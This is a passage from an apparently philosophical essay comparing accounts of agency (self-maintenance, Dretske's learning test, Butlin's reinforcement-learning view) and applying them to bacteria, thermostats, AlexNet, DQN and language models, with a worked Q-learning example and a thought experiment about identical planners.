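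Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-production, as John von Neumann showed with grids of squares that follow simple rules. But in such a simulation, a "membrane" decays only because the program includes a rule for decay. Otherwise the computer's memory would preserve it without any work by the simulated cell. This is a good reason to deny that a simulated cell keeps itself alive, but it doesn't apply to a robot that repairs its physical wheels.

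### What survival leaves out

Self-maintenance explains why food is good for a bacterium, but it doesn't as clearly explain someone's goal of finishing a crossword. An agent can also have a goal that works against its own survival. Jaeger concedes that some organisms sacrifice themselves, usually to benefit their relatives, and that people sometimes kill themselves.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) deal with such cases by extending self-maintenance from bodies to habits. A person's habits support one another, and acting on them keeps them going. Someone who thinks of themselves as a philosopher works hard to get a sentence right because the task belongs to the network of interests that makes up that identity. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from the self-sustaining chemistry of the first cells to human autonomy.

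This makes the account much more plausible for people, but it also weakens the case against machines. If a network of habits can give rise to norms, the norms don't have to come directly from metabolism, so a robot whose behaviour sustained its own habits might qualify without making its own parts. Anyone who wants to exclude it has to add that such habits count only in a living body.

### The verdict on language models

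Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to language models. They accept that models would meet the conditions under a functionalist view, which defines mental states by what they do. A person who reads a forecast of rain and takes an umbrella has drawn an inference from a representation of the world, and a language model can draw the same inference. But Barandiaran and Almendros think an agent needs more than correct inferences.

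They find that a language model fails completely on individuality. It depends on people to build and maintain it, and its own activity doesn't produce it. It's also unclear whether the agent would be the text passing through the network, the fixed operations that transform that text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs.

Barandiaran and Almendros also find that the model has no norms of its own. Training adjusts it to reduce an error that engineers have defined, and a bad answer doesn't threaten its existence. Its output still looks purposeful because the model learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and because further training kept it within limits that people accept. They say the model never notices its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look, and they take this as evidence that it has no stake in the result. But they also describe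 newer "reasoning" models that have learned to plan and to evaluate their own steps, which weakens this evidence. Even a model that checked its work perfectly, though, could still be applying a standard that came from its trainers.

The verdict on asymmetry is mixed. A prompt starts the model, and after training the network keeps no record of what it processes. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes. Yet each word the model writes becomes input for the next, so it partly creates the conditions it responds to. External memory, tools and planning routines strengthen this effect. Barandiaran and Almendros call the result an "interlocutor automaton", a kind of library that can hold a conversation, rather than an agent.

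### Did evolution assign the goals of animals?

One reply is that nobody chooses their first goals. A bacterium swims toward sugar because its ancestors that did so left more descendants. If an outside origin disqualifies the cart's goal, it seems to disqualify the bacterium's too.

This reply assumes that natural selection and design are alike in the way that matters, which defenders of self-maintenance can deny. The cart serves its engineer's purpose, whereas evolution has no purposes for the bacterium to serve. They can add that a bacterium dies if it finds no sugar. But defenders who argue this way give up the claim that a goal's origin decides whose goal it is, and rely instead on what happens to the system if it fails. Jaeger's predictions also fit the claim about failure better. He expects that artificial general intelligence, if it ever arrives, will come out of a biological laboratory,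 so he can't think that being made by people rules out agency.

Franklin and Graesser avoid the problem by allowing an agent's agenda to come from its designer. But they then have to assume that a goal belongs to whatever system it currently guides, even a thermostat. Barandiaran and colleagues object that definitions of this kind use words such as "goal" and "sensing" without explaining them.

### Goals that come from learning

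The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a test that excludes thermostats without requiring life. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. The bird pecks, finds the pellet tasty and becomes more likely to peck the next time its visual system enters that state. For Dretske, the pecking is then an action, because the state causes it, and came to cause it partly because the state correlates with red pellets. In his terms, the state represents the pellets and the bird's behaviour is under the control of thought.

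A thermostat has a state that correlates with low temperatures and switches on the heater, but it didn't learn this connection. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, didn't learn its response either. Dennett asked why learning should matter when evolution and design can set up the same connection. Butlin admits that pointing out that plants and thermostats would otherwise qualify as agents isn't a satisfying answer. He suggests that an agent may need some independence from the information that went into its initial form, but he grants Dretske's claim that learning matters without fully defending it.

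Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that an agent has to control what it does, so the mechanism that produces its actions must be its own, and that a system comes to own its mechanism by learning. In his example, a program has to block an attacker that shows an arrow before moving left or right. At first the program doesn't know what the arrows mean, but success strengthens the connections that led to it. As the program learns, its designers hand over control. Räz has to assume that ownership consists in this transfer. He accepts that people aren't agents when they are born. His view would also exclude bacteria, since Jaeger and colleagues say that bacteria acquire new models only through evolution.

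Butlin thinks Dretske's test is too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to assign pictures to 1,000 categories. During training it developed internal patterns that correlated with pandas, and those patterns came to cause the answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore passes the test, although it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its training gave it the correct answer for each picture, and its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next.

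Reinforcement learning differs on both points. The learner gets a reward and not a correct answer, and its action affects what it meets next. Butlin's example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and after each action it adjusts that estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

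R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the next state, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards.

Suppose the parcel cart learns this way, with a reward of 10 for reaching the depot, a γ of 0.9 and estimates that start at zero. Suppose also that each update corrects the whole error and that the cart drives the same four squares east on every trip. On the first trip, only the last move's value changes, rising to 10. On the second trip, the third move leads to a state worth 10, so its value becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The second move's value reaches 8.1 on the third trip. On the fourth trip, the first move's value reaches 7.29 because it leads toward the depot, even though the move itself earns no reward.

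Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental and proposes that reinforcement learners are agents because they show it. More generally, he holds that having a goal requires a particular kind of history of learning or selection, which sets the standard by which the system succeeds or fails. The heart has such a standard too, since it can pump well or badly, but it isn't an agent. His claim is about running systems, not abstract algorithms, so it is compatible with Jaeger's point that a list of instructions doesn't act.

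People still choose the system's rewards, so Butlin must assume that a goal can belong to a system even though someone else decided what would count as success. Animals offer some support for this assumption, because a bird doesn't choose to find food pellets tasty.

The criteria disagree about almost every system:

| System | Franklin and Graesser | Barandiaran and colleagues | Dretske | Butlin |
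|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly, through natural selection |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Controller C, with map and depot typed in | Yes | No | No | No |
| AlexNet | No | No | Yes | No |
| DQN | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A language model would be a mixed case for Butlin. Its first training resembles AlexNet's, because it learns to match the next word in a text. Later training may reward it for the outcome of many steps, such as a long calculation or a series of tool requests, which could give it goals in his sense. Two models with the same design could then differ in whether they are agents because of their training.

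### Two identical planners

Suppose an engineer writes a planner for the cart, with a map, a search routine and the depot as its goal. A second planner starts without a goal and acquires one by trial and error, until every number in its memory matches the first planner's. If the two planners run on identical carts, both carts will respond the same way when someone shuts the door, rewires the motors or closes the depot. They will also learn the same things from the same later experience.

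A self-maintenance requirement can't distinguish the two planners. Neither cart makes its own parts, and if both did, both planners would meet the requirement. But Dretske, Räz and Butlin all have reason to count only the second planner as an agent. No experiment on the carts could support that judgment, so it would have to rest on records of how each planner came about.

Origin does matter for some properties. A perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery, although it buys the same things as a real one until someone finds out. Owning a goal may depend on origin too. If so, the learned planner owns its goal and the other doesn't, but this difference doesn't help explain what either cart does next.

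Copying makes the historical view harder to apply. A company can train a network once and run thousands of copies, none of which went through the training. If the copies don't own their goals, only the system that did the learning is an agent, though its copies do the same work. If they do own them, a copied file can pass on the history of learning that ownership requires. An engineer who printed out the learned planner's memory and typed it into a new cart could presumably pass it on too. The new cart would lack that history only if the engineer had arrived at the same numbers independently. A defender of the historical view can accept all this, because the learner's experience explains the numbers in the copies but not in the independent planner. That difference is real and doesn't depend on an observer, but it is a difference in how the planners got their goal, and the copies and the independent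 planner all now use that goal to choose their routes.

A system's history is more useful when nobody can read its memory. The example stipulates that both planners have the same goal, but with a real trained network, people may know only which behaviour earned rewards. If the cart always found its reward on the same square, an experimenter could see from its training record that it might be seeking either that square or the depot, and would know to move the depot to find out which.
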